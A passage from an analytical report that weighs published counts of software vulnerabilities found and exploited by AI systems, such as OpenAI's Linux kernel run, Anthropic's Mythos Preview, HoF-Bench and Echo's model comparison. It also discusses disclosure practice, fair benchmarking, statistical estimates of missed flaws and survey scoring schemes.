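4. Exploit agents produced 1,169 working attacks that gave full control. After removing duplicates, OpenAI counted 948 separate vulnerabilities. The agents also showed that another 291 flaws could leak information.
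5. Further agents wrote a patch for each of the 948.

Requiring an attack to take full control of the machine is a much stricter test than requiring a crash, because an ordinary user who gains an administrator's powers has broken the system's security. The attacks also had to work on a standard desktop version of Linux with its usual protections on, such as loading the kernel at an unpredictable address. The 948 findings are therefore far more likely to be real vulnerabilities than the entries in an unfiltered list of crashes.

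A flaw in the virtual machine can distort the results of an exploit test. OpenNET's *948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux с подтверждёнными эксплоитами для получения прав root* (2026) describes an agent that kept causing a crash when it tried to exploit a kernel flaw. The agent traced the crashes to a flaw in QEMU, the program that simulated the computer, and reported that flaw too. A less careful system might have recorded the crash as evidence of a kernel flaw.

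Whether an attack works also depends on the installation. Google's kernelCTF contest rewards people who break into a hardened version of Linux that exposes less of the kernel to users. Of OpenAI's 948 root attacks, 21 worked there, or about 2%. That is still a high number, since human and machine contestants had demonstrated 26 such attacks in the contest during 2026. The 21 are more relevant to someone who runs a hardened server, and the 948 to someone who runs shared desktop computers.

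It is less clear how many of the flaws were new to the maintainers. When OpenAI finished the study, the kernel's main version included fixes for 61, developers were preparing fixes for 43, and people were publicly discussing another 299. These figures include the work of other researchers and developers. Fadilpašić (2026) highlights the 299, nearly a third of the total, in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel security issues*.

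Some of those discussions may have begun because OpenAI sent a report, and others because somebody else had found the same flaw, but the published figures don't separate the two. If OpenAI's reports prompted everything at these three stages, all 948 flaws could be zero-days. If other people had independently found all 403 flaws at these stages, only 545 could be. The number unknown to the maintainers when OpenAI's agents found them is probably between 545 and 948, but it may be below 545 because the maintainers also receive private reports.

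The strictest reading counts only fixes that the maintainers have accepted, because a patch is just a proposal until they merge it. They had accepted at most 61 fixes for the 948 flaws, or 6%. Headlines gave a far higher count. Leong (2026), in *OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux*, writes that the system found and fixed nearly 1,000 flaws, but the same article describes the patches as candidates for human review. OpenAI had sent the maintainers hundreds of reports and patches, starting with the most serious, and was still reviewing the rest. OpenNET describes a final stage in which a person checks every attack and patch, but evidently not all 948 had been checked when OpenAI announced the result.

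An earlier run in July, with a different model, found 166 vulnerabilities and cost $514,000, or about $3,100 per vulnerability. The later run cost $1.21 million, or about $1,300 per vulnerability. Adding the two vulnerability totals could double-count flaws that nobody fixed between the runs.

### Zero-days from FuzzingBrain V2 and the AI Cyber Challenge

Maintainers had fixed all 29 zero-days reported in the FuzzingBrain V2 abstract, so these finds reached a later stage than most of Anthropic's or OpenAI's. The paper's introduction gives a total of 41, which may come from a different date or include finds at earlier stages, so 29 is the safer figure.

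Two of the 29, or 7%, have CVE numbers, compared with 28% of Anthropic's patched findings in May. The other 27 were not necessarily harmless. The paper's crash-based definition includes many bugs that a maintainer would quietly fix without an advisory. The projects may also have had different habits in assigning CVEs, or Anthropic may have concentrated on more serious flaws. The 29 are well confirmed as bugs, but their importance for security is still mostly unknown.

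DARPA announced 18 zero-days from the AI Cyber Challenge's final in August 2025, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25. The count may have risen because reports that matched none of the planted flaws took time to sort through. DARPA noted that one project's maintainers had independently found and patched one of the 18 at about the same time. It counts as a zero-day if the team's system found it first, but the maintainers would have fixed it anyway.

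The organisers included a few real zero-days among the contest's flaws. Unusually, these can count towards both a detection rate and a total of zero-days, so adding the two results together without checking for overlap could count the same flaw twice.

Each of these contest finds came with an input that made the program fail, so it passed the second step. We cannot tell from the total alone how many the maintainers later fixed or considered security problems.

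### Publishing counts before the fixes

Anthropic's main argument for publishing early totals is that confirmed flaws lag behind what models can do because disclosure is delayed. By long-standing convention, a finder keeps a flaw secret for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner, so that users have time to update. If Anthropic had published only patched flaws in April 2026, defenders would have seen less than 1% of what the model had found and might have concluded that little had changed.

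An early warning is useful if people can act on it. Software companies could hire more reviewers and prepare to install updates faster, even without knowing which programs had flaws. But the warning adds little for organisations that are already overwhelmed. When Echo surveyed more than 80 US security leaders in July, 37% said their biggest obstacle was detecting more vulnerabilities than they could fix, and only 11% planned to make more detection their next investment.

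The objection to an early count is that nobody outside the company can check it. The security writer Bruce Schneier complained in June that almost none of the reported flaws had a patch and that something about the data seemed wrong. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he calls the company's refusal to release details "a big problem". The developer also benefits from a large number, because it makes the model look powerful. Later review results have made the May count more believable, but readers in May could not have known that they would.

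Anthropic tries to answer this objection with cryptographic commitments. It runs the text of a finding through a hash function, which turns it into a short code, and publishes the code in a public ledger. Nobody can work out the text from the code, and changing a single letter of the text would produce a completely different code. When Anthropic later publishes the text, anyone can recompute the code and check that it matches. The ledger had 7,349 entries in November, and withdrawn findings stay on it, so the company can't quietly drop its mistakes.

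A matching code proves that Anthropic had written the finding down by the time it published the code, but it doesn't prove that the flaw is real, because a false alarm would match too. The commitment date on each entry comes from Anthropic's own records and may be earlier than the date on which the code appeared. Garrity found that the company had updated the ledger only twice in its first months, so outsiders could confirm the timing of a discovery only roughly. Most of the 37,966 candidates have no ledger entry.

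Under rules reported on 1 December 2026, the Linux kernel's maintainers handle bugs found with AI through the public process, without a period of secrecy. Rudra (2026) explains in *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences* that AI tools find the same bugs so quickly that secrecy only delays the fix. Antipov adds that developers keep the details of an attack out of the description of the fix. The maintainers are in effect assuming that somebody else already knows about any flaw an AI system can find.

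Public reports would make counts much easier to check, because anyone could see when a report arrived, whether it was a duplicate and how the maintainers replied. But attackers can read them too, and may work out an attack before a fix is ready. That risk is smaller if attackers can find the same flaws with similar tools, as the kernel's maintainers evidently believe, and larger for the hardest flaws, which perhaps only one unreleased model can find.

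## What a fair comparison must hold equal

When a new model finds flaws that its predecessors missed, it has often also had a larger budget, a better scaffold or more attempts. Such comparisons became a public dispute in April 2026, when Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview as a leap in cyber skills and critics replied that cheap models could recognise the same flaws. Neither side had run Mythos Preview and the cheap models under the same conditions.

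### Conditions that change a result

At least eight conditions besides the choice of model affect how many flaws a system finds:

- The version of the code. According to Fort, in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, the security company AISLE had already received five CVE numbers for flaws in curl. Once curl's maintainers had fixed those flaws, Mythos Preview could not find them again.
- Hints about location. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* tested models on a FreeBSD flaw that Mythos Preview had found. GPT-5.4 recognised it when it received only the faulty function, but in just 2 of 8 attempts when it received the whole file. ZeroDayBench varies such hints deliberately.
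- The harness. FuzzingBrain V2 received the right harness for each flaw in its 90% test, while the contest's finalists had to choose among as many as 47.
- The scaffold. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that one coding-agent session usefully covers about a tenth of a percent of a 100,000-line codebase. The company instead runs about fifty agents at once, each looking for one type of attack in one area.
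- Money and time. *Will It Mythos?* (2026), on the blog I've done some things, tested models on nine flaws that Mythos Preview had found. GPT-5.5 Pro used up its $100 budget after four of them. It had found two, and its score of 50% put it at the top of the table, above models that had found four of nine.
- The number of runs. Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026), in *HoF-Bench*, ran ten models on 95 flaws. Four runs found 12 to 20 more flaws per model than one run did.
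- Human help. In one of Fort's experiments, the open model Kimi K2 worked out in detail how an attack on OpenBSD would proceed, but only after a person had sent two follow-up prompts.
- The judge. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes a discovery test that also gives points for well-written reports. The specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber scored below the general GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI thinks its shorter reports were the reason.

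The same model name can refer to different checkpoints. Some early comparisons found Mythos Preview roughly level with GPT-5.5, but Epoch AI points out that several of them used an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which was much weaker than the version Anthropic's partners received in April.

### Equal scaffolds and equal costs

A researcher comparing two models should run both in the same scaffold, on the same code, with the same hints and number of runs. A company choosing a tool should instead give each system the same budget and let its developer pick the models and prompts, because the company will use the whole system.

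These two tests can have different winners. In HoF-Bench, GPT-5.6 luna found more flaws than any other model, 65 in four runs for $128. Twelve runs divided among three inexpensive models found 70 flaws for $66, so luna was the best model in that scaffold but not the best value. However, a combination chosen after seeing the results will look somewhat better than it is, and Simecek and colleagues describe their analysis of model combinations as exploratory.

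Model fees are also a small part of the cost. In runs without the optional step of summarising the code's context, the ten models produced an average of 3.4 distinct findings for each known flaw they found. If luna was typical, it produced about 220 findings for the 65 known flaws it found. If each finding took half an hour to review, as in the estimate that Stenberg cites, the review would cost about $8,000, some sixty times the model fees.

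A shared scaffold can also favor some models over others. Anthropic's scaffold lets an agent run the program to test suspected vulnerabilities, while the HoF-Bench scanner works only from the source code and reports at most five findings per run. A model that is unusually good at testing its suspicions by running code would gain nothing from that skill in HoF-Bench.

### The argument for a leap in discovery

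The argument that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at finding flaws has three premises:

1. It found severe flaws that had survived years of testing.
2. Organisations that used it reported far more flaws than before.
3. People had searched the same code just as hard with earlier models.

There is good evidence that the flaws were old and subtle. Besides the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw, Carlini and colleagues describe one in FFmpeg, a widely used video library. Its decoder records which "slice" of a frame each block of pixels belongs to, and uses the number 65,535 to mean "no slice". Ordinary videos have a few slices per frame, but a frame with 65,536 slices contains a real slice numbered 65,535. The decoder then treats a nonexistent block as real and writes outside its memory. The underlying mistake dates from 2003 and became a vulnerability in 2010.

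Neither flaw is among the most severe. The OpenBSD flaw lets an attacker crash a computer but not take it over, and Carlini and colleagues think the FFmpeg flaw would be hard to exploit. A 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD's file server was worse, because it gave an outsider full control.

Partners' reports support the second premise. Epoch AI quotes Palo Alto Networks as saying that frontier models, including Mythos Preview and some from OpenAI, did a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks. Mozilla considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, although the model found no entirely new classes of flaw.

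The third premise is the doubtful one. A flaw's age is evidence that people and fuzzers missed it, but researchers may never have searched for it with earlier language models. Anthropic ran Mythos Preview about a thousand times on OpenBSD, for just under $20,000, and several hundred times on FFmpeg, for about $10,000. A comparable search with an older model might have found some of the same flaws. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports that when the security company Vidoc tried to reproduce the OpenBSD find, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in three runs out of three and GPT-5.4 in none. But the flaw was already public, so the test is weak evidence about an open-ended search.

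In Anthropic's best comparison, each model ran once on each of about 7,000 entry points in open-source projects. Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 each produced roughly 250 to 275 crashes in the two mildest of five severity categories, while Mythos Preview produced 595. In the most serious category, where an attacker gains complete control over what the program does next, Mythos Preview produced ten crashes and the older models produced none.

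With an equal number of runs, Mythos Preview caused more than twice as many crashes as Opus 4.6. But according to Fort, Mythos Preview costs several times as much, so equal runs do not mean equal spending. In HoF-Bench, four runs found about one and a half times as many flaws as one run. If Opus 4.6 improved at the same rate, four runs would have produced about 370 to 400 crashes, and Mythos Preview's lead would shrink to roughly 50%. Several entry points may lead to the same flaw, so these are not counts of separate vulnerabilities.

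The evidence on exploitation is much clearer. Opus 4.6 turned flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. On Epoch AI's index, which mostly measures exploitation, Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval: 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

Epoch AI could not separate the model's skill at discovery from the effect of the large sum that Anthropic had committed to the search. It judged that the model's advantage in discovery probably lay more in fewer false alarms and better judgement of severity than in finding more flaws. Disagreements over the model's Critical ratings show that its judgement of severity can still be poor, even if it is better than that of earlier models. Anthropic later tested nine models on 21 bugs, using the same method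 and number of runs for each. Newer models found far more of the bugs, although they may have remembered some of them.

### AISLE's argument against a leap

Fort, AISLE's founder and chief scientist, argued that the system around a model matters more than the model. The argument has two premises:

1. Small, cheap models recognise the flaws that Anthropic showcased.
2. Recognising a flaw in an isolated function is the hard part of finding it.

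Fort gave eight models the faulty FreeBSD function, which copies login data from the network into a space that may be too small for it. All eight detected the flaw, including a model that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs $0.11 per million tokens. On the subtler OpenBSD flaw, results ranged from a complete explanation by GPT-OSS-120b, another small open model, to Qwen3 32B's classification of the code as robust. Fort calls the capability "jagged" because the rankings changed so much from task to task.

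These results establish the first premise for the FreeBSD flaw and partly for the OpenBSD one. The second premise is doubtful. Fort told the models in the prompts that the data's length came from the network and, in some of them, suggested considering "wraparound", the kind of arithmetic mistake behind the OpenBSD flaw. Fort acknowledges that the results are an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous scan.

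After a reader's challenge, Fort also tested models on the repaired FreeBSD function. Six models examined it three times each, and in 12 of the 18 attempts they reported a vulnerability that was no longer there. The cheapest model gave the same verdict every time, before and after the repair. It had correctly explained the overflow in the faulty version, but its verdict did not show whether a function had the necessary check.

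Semgrep's test on the whole FreeBSD file is closer to a real search, because Anthropic also assigned each agent a file. Qwen 3.6-plus, the best open model, found the flaw in one of eight attempts. Opus 4.6 named the right function in seven, though after first suspecting the wrong one. The result weakens the case for open models, which did far worse without the function isolated for them. It also weakens Anthropic's case for its new model, because an older Anthropic model could usually find the flaw used to showcase the new one. Semgrep sells code scanners, so it has an interest in how buyers see both the open models and Anthropic's.

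Some cheap models can do more than recognise an isolated function. *AI agents vs code vulnerabilities* tested whether inexpensive agents could find one real bug in a full source tree. GPT-5.4 mini traced the bug and explained it correctly in all three runs. Claude Haiku 4.5 also traced it each time but never identified which part mattered. The test did not include Mythos Preview.

Fort answers the objection about isolated functions by arguing that a good scaffold does the isolating. If a model is cheap enough, a system can show it every function in a project, so nobody needs to know in advance where the flaw is. This is a reasonable answer, but because vulnerable functions are so rare, the hard part becomes rejecting false alarms. Fort agrees that filtering is essential, so the claim is about complete systems, and the test on isolated functions did not include one.

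AISLE's record is better evidence for that claim. By July 2026, the company had been credited with more than 280 CVEs in 78 projects. But Fort says the company's systems have used many models, including Anthropic's, so the record doesn't show that cheap models were enough.

### HoF-Bench

AISLE built HoF-Bench to test the claim more systematically. It contains 95 flaws in eight projects, including OpenSSL, curl and several web applications. For each flaw, a scanner receives one to seven files that include the faulty code, typically about 900 lines in total. It is not told what kind of flaw to look for. The model reports suspected flaws, and three rounds of review and a final decision remove the weak ones. Another model then credits a report only if it identifies the right code, cause, attack condition and effect.

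The best result was luna's 65 of 95, or 68%, with a 95% interval of 59% to 77%. None of the ten models was a frontier model. The results depended heavily on the programming language, as these figures for four runs with the context step show:

| Language | Flaws | Typical (median) model | Best model | Missed by all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript | 24 | 81% | 100% | 0 |
| PHP | 26 | 63% | 73% | 2 |
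| C | 45 | 31% | 62% | 9 |

The flaws Anthropic showcased were in C code, where the cheap models did worst. Simecek and colleagues suggest that in web applications the files alone usually show which data an attacker controls, while a flaw in C often depends on conditions built up across many function calls.

HoF-Bench improves on the test with isolated functions because the model has to find the flaw within whole files. But the answer key still determines which files the model receives. The benchmark also measures only the detection rate, because nobody checked whether the unmatched reports were real. Nor can it show that cheap models match Mythos Preview, which might have found all 95 flaws.

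The largest problem is how the flaws were selected. AISLE's own system found every flaw in the set, so the 68% is a share of only the flaws that AISLE can find. The scanner in the experiment also follows the design of an earlier AISLE tool.

*Will It Mythos?* has the opposite bias, in favor of Mythos Preview. That model had already found all nine flaws in the test, so it scores nine out of nine by construction. The best models to finish the test, including GPT-5.5, found four. With so few flaws, that result is consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from 19% to 73%. A neutral test would need flaws that neither side had selected, such as newly planted ones or ones that people had found without AI.

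Simecek and colleagues, who wrote HoF-Bench, all worked for or with AISLE, a company that sells vulnerability detection. In its article *Attackers Are Using AI to Find Vulnerabilities in Your Code*, AISLE uses the benchmark to argue that older scanners miss important flaws. In October 2026, AISLE announced that it would join Cohere, which develops language models. Simecek and colleagues disclose their interest and have published the dataset and the output of every run.

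### Reports from users

Curl's maintainers had already run several AI scanners on its code before Mythos Preview found its one low-severity flaw. Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos Preview found issues "to any particular higher or more advanced degree" than earlier tools.

Epoch AI concluded that earlier tools had apparently found everything in curl that Mythos Preview would have found. AISLE later found six more flaws in curl that received CVE numbers, including the oldest issue anyone had reported in the project. Fort presents these as flaws that Mythos Preview missed. By the same reasoning, Mythos Preview found a flaw that AISLE had missed, since AISLE had already searched curl. To rank the two systems, someone would have to run both on the same version of curl with the same budget.

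*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, a review by a penetration tester, calls the curl result "real but not decisive" because Mozilla and Palo Alto Networks had the opposite experience. Those companies' code may have been scanned less with AI beforehand, or it may have contained more flaws.

Cloudflare made a more direct comparison. It used Mythos Preview on more than fifty of its own repositories and ran other frontier models in the same scaffold. The other models found "a fair number" of the same bugs but usually stopped before combining them into a working attack, which fits Epoch AI's distinction between discovery and exploitation. Cloudflare calls Mythos Preview a real step forward and says its reports were easier to act on, but it gives no counts, so the size of any gap in discovery is unknown.

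XBOW, which sells automated security testing, had early access to Mythos Preview and compared six models on its own set of web exploits. The test measures exploitation. XBOW reported the results as odds (successes divided by failures), which can make a difference look large. A rise in the success rate from 80% to 90%, for example, raises the odds from 4 to 9. Epoch AI converted the odds back to rates for its index but could not confirm further details with XBOW.

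Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* tested one type of permission error, in which a user can access another user's data by changing an identifier in a request.

| Model | Precision | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 76.5% | 38.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 83.3% | 29.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.0% | 23.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68.0% | 14.3% |
| Claude Mythos | 80.0% | 13.9% |

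In Semgrep's test, Mythos had no advantage, even over Opus 4.7, an older general-purpose model. Anthropic's showcase examples were mostly memory errors, which a sanitizer can confirm, so a model that is good at experiments may gain less on flaws that depend on who should have access. The test covers only one type of flaw, and Semgrep's business benefits if buyers think a famous model is not enough.

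### Two models in OpenAI's Linux pipeline

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that OpenAI searched the Linux kernel twice, using the same research harness but different models. GPT-5.6 Sol found 166 flaws in the July run, and GPT-6 Cyber found 948 in the later one.

The later run cost about 2.4 times as much. With that budget, Sol would have found about 390 flaws if its finds had grown in proportion to spending. The actual number would probably have been lower, because the easiest flaws tend to be found first. The extra spending alone therefore doesn't explain GPT-6 Cyber's lead.

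The comparison still doesn't isolate discovery, because a flaw counts only if the agents also built a working attack. GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 flaws and exploited 55% of them. If Sol had reproduced 1,000 and exploited only 166, GPT-6 Cyber would be less than twice as good at discovery but more than three times as good at turning a confirmed flaw into an attack. We would need to know how many flaws Sol reproduced to tell how much of the difference comes from discovery.

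### What three models found in the same code

Echo's November 2026 test compared Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and the open-weight GLM-5.3 using the same scaffold, the same versions of three open-source projects and the same validation process. Filtering reduced 446 findings to 121 distinct potential issues. Mitchell reports that 100 of these were each found by only one model, 20 by two models and one by all three.

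Mythos 5.1 had the most validated findings overall, but Sol did better on one project, and GLM-5.3 found issues that the other two missed. The search cost $303 with Mythos 5.1, $30 with Sol and $22 with GLM-5.3. Ten searches with Sol would have cost about as much as one with Mythos 5.1, so the study compares models in one scaffold rather than systems at equal cost.

The small overlap suggests that all three missed a great deal. If most of the issues that one model finds are new to the others, a fourth model would probably find more. Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate how many species live in a forest from how often each one turns up in separate surveys. A standard formula, from the statistician Anne Chao, gives a minimum for the total *N*:

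$$N \ge S + \frac{t-1}{t}\cdot\frac{Q_1^2}{2Q_2} = 121 + \frac{2}{3}\cdot\frac{100^2}{2\times 20} \approx 288$$

Here *S* is the number of distinct issues found, *t* is the number of models, and *Q*₁ and *Q*₂ are the numbers of issues found by exactly one and exactly two models.

To see where the formula comes from, suppose that each issue has some chance *p* of being found by any one model, and that the models work independently. The expected number that all three miss is the sum of (1 − *p*)³ over all issues. The expected numbers found by one model and by two are the sums of 3*p*(1 − *p*)² and 3*p*²(1 − *p*). A standard inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz) connects the three sums:

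$$\left(\sum p(1-p)^2\right)^2 \le \sum (1-p)^3 \cdot \sum p^2(1-p)$$

Replacing the sums with Echo's counts gives at least (100/3)² ÷ (20/3), or about 167 missed issues. Adding the 121 issues found gives a total of at least 288. Nobody has a complete list of the issues in the code, but by this estimate the three models together found at most 42% of them.

Random variation in the counts alone gives a 95% interval of roughly 210 to 420 for this estimate. It also depends on several assumptions:

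- All 121 issues are real. If 30 of the 100 that only one model found were false alarms, the estimate would fall to about 173. Echo sent the 55 issues that models had rated High or Critical to automated testing and confirmed 31 of them as High, so the true status of many others is less certain.
- Echo recognised every duplicate. If 20 of the 100 were really ten issues that two models had described differently, the estimate would be about 182.
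- The models are equally likely to find a given issue and do so independently. If they tend to find the same easy issues because some are simply harder than others, the true total is higher than 288. If they specialise in different types of flaw, or if one finds far more than the others, the overlap shrinks and 288 may be too high.

Echo concludes that choosing a different model leads to finding different flaws, but its counts would look almost the same if the models had no specialities. The models found an average of about 48 issues each, a sixth of 288. If three models each picked a sixth of 288 issues at random, on average 100 issues would be found by one model, 20 by two and 1.3 by all three.

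Echo could test this by running one model three times and measuring how much those runs overlap. In HoF-Bench, four runs of luna found 65 flaws, while one run each of the four leading models found 68 on average. Mixing models found only about three more flaws, but the other three models were weaker than luna, so the benefit of variety may be larger. Echo, a software supply chain company, also has a commercial interest in the result. Its co-founder used the study to argue that companies need continuous validation and fixes in addition to running several models.

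## What the surveys of the field summarise

Surveys summarise published studies of vulnerability detection, describing how researchers built and tested their systems and which datasets and tasks they favoured. They are a poor guide to which detector is best, because they often list scores from different tests side by side.

### How surveys choose their papers

Ristea and colleagues began with 965 articles from four research databases and a manual search. For the database search, a title had to include "vulnerability detection" or "vulnerability discovery". After removing duplicates, they judged 395 of the remaining 877 articles relevant. They then kept those with at least five citations a year, read the full texts and selected 87.

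These rules suit Ristea and colleagues' question of how influential papers shape later work. They describe several loops. In one, a well-known set of labelled functions encourages researchers to build function classifiers, which create demand for more labelled functions. Most of the available datasets are in C or C++, and 87% of single-language articles cover one of those two. They identify twelve such problems and argue that fixing them one at a time won't work, because each reinforces the others.

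The selection rules also affect the percentages. A citation threshold probably favours papers that follow common conventions, so the 86% that give only a yes-or-no answer are a share of influential work and may not be typical of the field. The title search can also miss research on agents, which often uses other words in its titles. It would not have matched the CyberGym paper or the review of DARPA's contest, although Ristea and colleagues discuss the contest separately as a case study.

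Another survey can cover almost entirely different work. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents security duality*, searched seven databases, mainly for literature from 2022 to 2025. They preferred papers from leading conferences and journals, added influential preprints, and excluded work not specifically about agents. Detection is only one of their topics, alongside attacks on the agents themselves.

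Researchers whose surveys differ in scope agree that the field needs better shared benchmarks. Ristea and colleagues say that reported scores are an unreliable measure of progress because good benchmarks are lacking. Ahi and Valizadeh (2026), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) and Generative AI in Cybersecurity and Privacy*, call for standardised public benchmarks so that people can compare systems objectively.

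### Scores from different tests

*From Vulnerabilities to Remediation* (Bašić and Giaretta, 2024), a review of language models and code security, lists several studies in which a language model beat other machine-learning detectors.

| System | Score | Best or named rival | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A detection framework | 75.3% | 52.0% | Accuracy |
| A second framework | 92.73% | 89.53% | F1 |
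| Qwen2-7B, trained for the task | 91.44% | 83.39% | Average accuracy |
| Best setup in a test of 16 language models | 65% | – | F1 |

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct, while F1 ignores safe code that a detector correctly passes, so these scores do not establish that the second framework is the best of the four. The two measures can move in opposite directions when the share of vulnerable code changes. The next table shows this for the imaginary detector from the earlier explanation of base rates, which finds 90% of vulnerable functions and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones.

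| Test set | Detector's F1 | Detector's accuracy | Accuracy of a tool that never reports anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the functions vulnerable | 92% | 92.5% | 50% |
| PrimeVul's proportions | 51% | 94.9% | 97.0% |
| 10 vulnerable functions in 10,000 | 3% | 95.0% | 99.9% |

The detector is the same in every row, but a survey could report its F1 as 92% or 3%, depending on the test set. The 65% in the first table is just as hard to interpret. It would be a poor result on a balanced set, where a tool that flags every function has an F1 of 67%, but a very good one on a set with PrimeVul's proportions.

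The gap between two systems in the same study is more informative, provided both ran on the same data. By that measure, the framework with 75.3% accuracy did best, with a lead of 23 points over the next-best system, compared with three points for the framework with 92.73%. But a large lead can also mean that the other system was weak. If half of the test cases in the study with the 23-point lead were vulnerable, the next-best system, at about 52%, was barely more accurate than random guessing.

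Scores also depend on what the system has to report. *Harnessing Large Language Models for Software Vulnerability Detection* (2024) found that language models often described the flaw correctly but assigned it to the wrong category in the standard list of weakness types. Such an answer counts as correct if the system only has to say whether the code is vulnerable, but not if it must also give the right category. Datasets also differ in how many of their labels are wrong, and studies from different years use different models.

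Bašić and Giaretta do not rank the studies, and they mention others in which specialised detectors beat language models. Ranking the systems would require rerunning them all on the same code with the same scoring rule.

### Tracing a lead of 26 to 29 points

Some summaries give a single figure for the advantage of language models over older tools. Ahi, Agrawal and Valizadeh (2026), in *LLM Scalability Risk for Agentic-AI and Model Supply Chain Security*, put it at 26 to 29 percentage points of recall. Their paper draws on 70 academic, industry and policy sources from 2018 to 2025, and includes this comparison:

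| Method | Recall on zero-days | Average delay | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static analysers | 62% | 80 ms | 11% |
| Language model with symbolic execution | 88% | 105 ms | 13% |
| Language model with graph-based analysis | 91% | 96 ms | 12% |

The paper doesn't name the static analysers, the language models or the code behind these figures, or give the number of flaws or a source. The table mentions one benchmark, CySecBench, in a column about how easy the results are to interpret. But according to Ahi and Valizadeh, CySecBench is a collection of more than 12,000 security-related prompts, so it could not have produced the recall figures.

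The 62% most likely comes from a 2024 benchmark by Lisha and others, which Ahi and colleagues cite a few lines earlier for the claim that specially trained language models outperform static analysers. They give no figures from it. Ahi and Valizadeh describe the same benchmark at greater length, also without a recall figure, and the two papers' reference lists place it at different conferences. Neither paper links the 62% to a particular experiment.

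Without a description of the experiment, even the column headings are ambiguous. The "zero-days" must have been flaws the testers already knew about, perhaps old ones presented without a description, as in CVE-Bench. "False positives" could mean a false-positive rate or a false discovery rate. In a project with 10 vulnerable functions among 10,000, the graph-based method would raise about 1,200 false alarms if the figure is a false-positive rate, and about one if it is a false discovery rate.

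Comparisons whose method is known also give quite different results. In the project-scale study by Li and colleagues, no static analyser found more than 15% of the known flaws, and most warnings from nearly all the tools were false. The methods based on language models took several hours to several days. *Harnessing Large Language Models for Software Vulnerability Detection* compared both kinds of tool on the same data and found only a small difference in F1, although the two static analysers completely missed six of the 17 types of flaw. The static analysers were also orders of magnitude faster, whereas the delays in Ahi and colleagues' table are nearly equal.

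The table could still be right, since a test on short, simple code might produce such figures. The figures may also be illustrative. Elsewhere in the paper, Ahi and colleagues describe two deployments as hypothetical, but they don't say whether the recall figures are hypothetical too. Until someone identifies the test, the gap of 26 to 29 points should not count as evidence that language models are better.

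### Levels of autonomy and correctness

In their November 2026 review, Lbath and colleagues examine what systems have done on real software and how much of the work people still had to do, rather than combining benchmark scores. They say that earlier surveys of detection, including one by Sheng et al. and one by Kaniewski et al., assess neither a system's autonomy nor the strength of the evidence.

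The review adapts the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars:

| Level | What the system can do |
|---|---|
| A0 | Nothing in the task |
| A1 | Advise a person, who performs every action |
| A2 | Carry out specific steps that a person sets |
| A3 | Plan and run the whole task, though a person prepares each target or helps when it gets stuck |
| A4 | Complete the task on a given target without human help |
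| A5 | Choose its own targets, work on many of them over long periods and recover from its own failures |

A system gets a separate level for discovering flaws, validating them, writing patches and checking patches. It must also be right often enough, and the review uses four categories for this:

- **C0:** most results are wrong, so the level does not count.
- **C1:** most results are right, but each still needs checking.
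- **C2:** results are right as often as an expert's, or about 90% of the time if nobody has published a rate for experts.
- **C3:** results are as good as in C2, on code that experts and fuzzers had already examined for years.

So A4·C2 means that a system works alone on a given target and about nine in ten of its results are right.

These categories measure precision, because nobody knows how many flaws a system misses in real software. Precision also indicates how much checking people will have to do. But it favours cautious systems. If a program has 1,000 flaws, a system that sends ten reports, nine of them correct, qualifies for C2 even though it misses 991. A system that sends 1,000 reports, 600 of them correct, gets only C1. Lbath and colleagues record recall when a source gives it, but it doesn't affect the category.

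### Depending on developers' reports

The review also grades the evidence for each result. E1 means the only source is the organisation that built the system. E2 means the report includes details others can check, such as named targets or published advisories. E3 means an independent party has confirmed the result. C3 requires at least E2. The review keeps benchmark results separate, including those on planted flaws such as DARPA's.

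The review's broad conclusions hold without the E1 evidence, which consists of developers' unsupported statements. The review rates four tasks at four levels of access, from systems used only inside a laboratory to models that anyone can download. Of the 16 combinations of task and access, 14 have reached A4 or A5. Without the E1 evidence, 13 have, and the first A4 result for discovery moves from June to August 2025.

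Grading can't correct for what developers choose to publish. A company can report its best project accurately and leave out the rest. The review also records the first time anyone reached a level. As more groups try, the best published result will tend to rise even if the typical system does not improve.

Precision also depends on which reports people count. The tool RepoAudit reached A3·C2 because maintainers had confirmed or fixed 94% of the bugs it reported. In Li and colleagues' test, only 5% of its warnings were correct. The two studies used different code and, in at least some tests, different models. But the gap is most likely so large because the first figure covers bugs sent to maintainers, while the second covers everything the tool flagged.

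The June 2025 result raises a similar problem. Companies on the bug-reporting platform HackerOne judged 72% of 886 closed reports from XBOW's agent to be genuine. Lbath and colleagues acknowledge that XBOW's staff reviewed the reports before sending them, but their rules don't lower an agent's autonomy level when people check its results afterwards. The agent therefore gets A4, the level for working alone, but if the staff removed bad reports, part of its precision comes from them.

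Even an E3 grade needs careful reading. Claude Mythos Preview received A4·C3 for discovery in May 2026, and according to the review, independent firms confirmed 90.6% of 1,752 assessed findings. But the findings were not a random sample, and CyberScoop reported that Anthropic did some of the assessment itself.

### Using agents to read the literature

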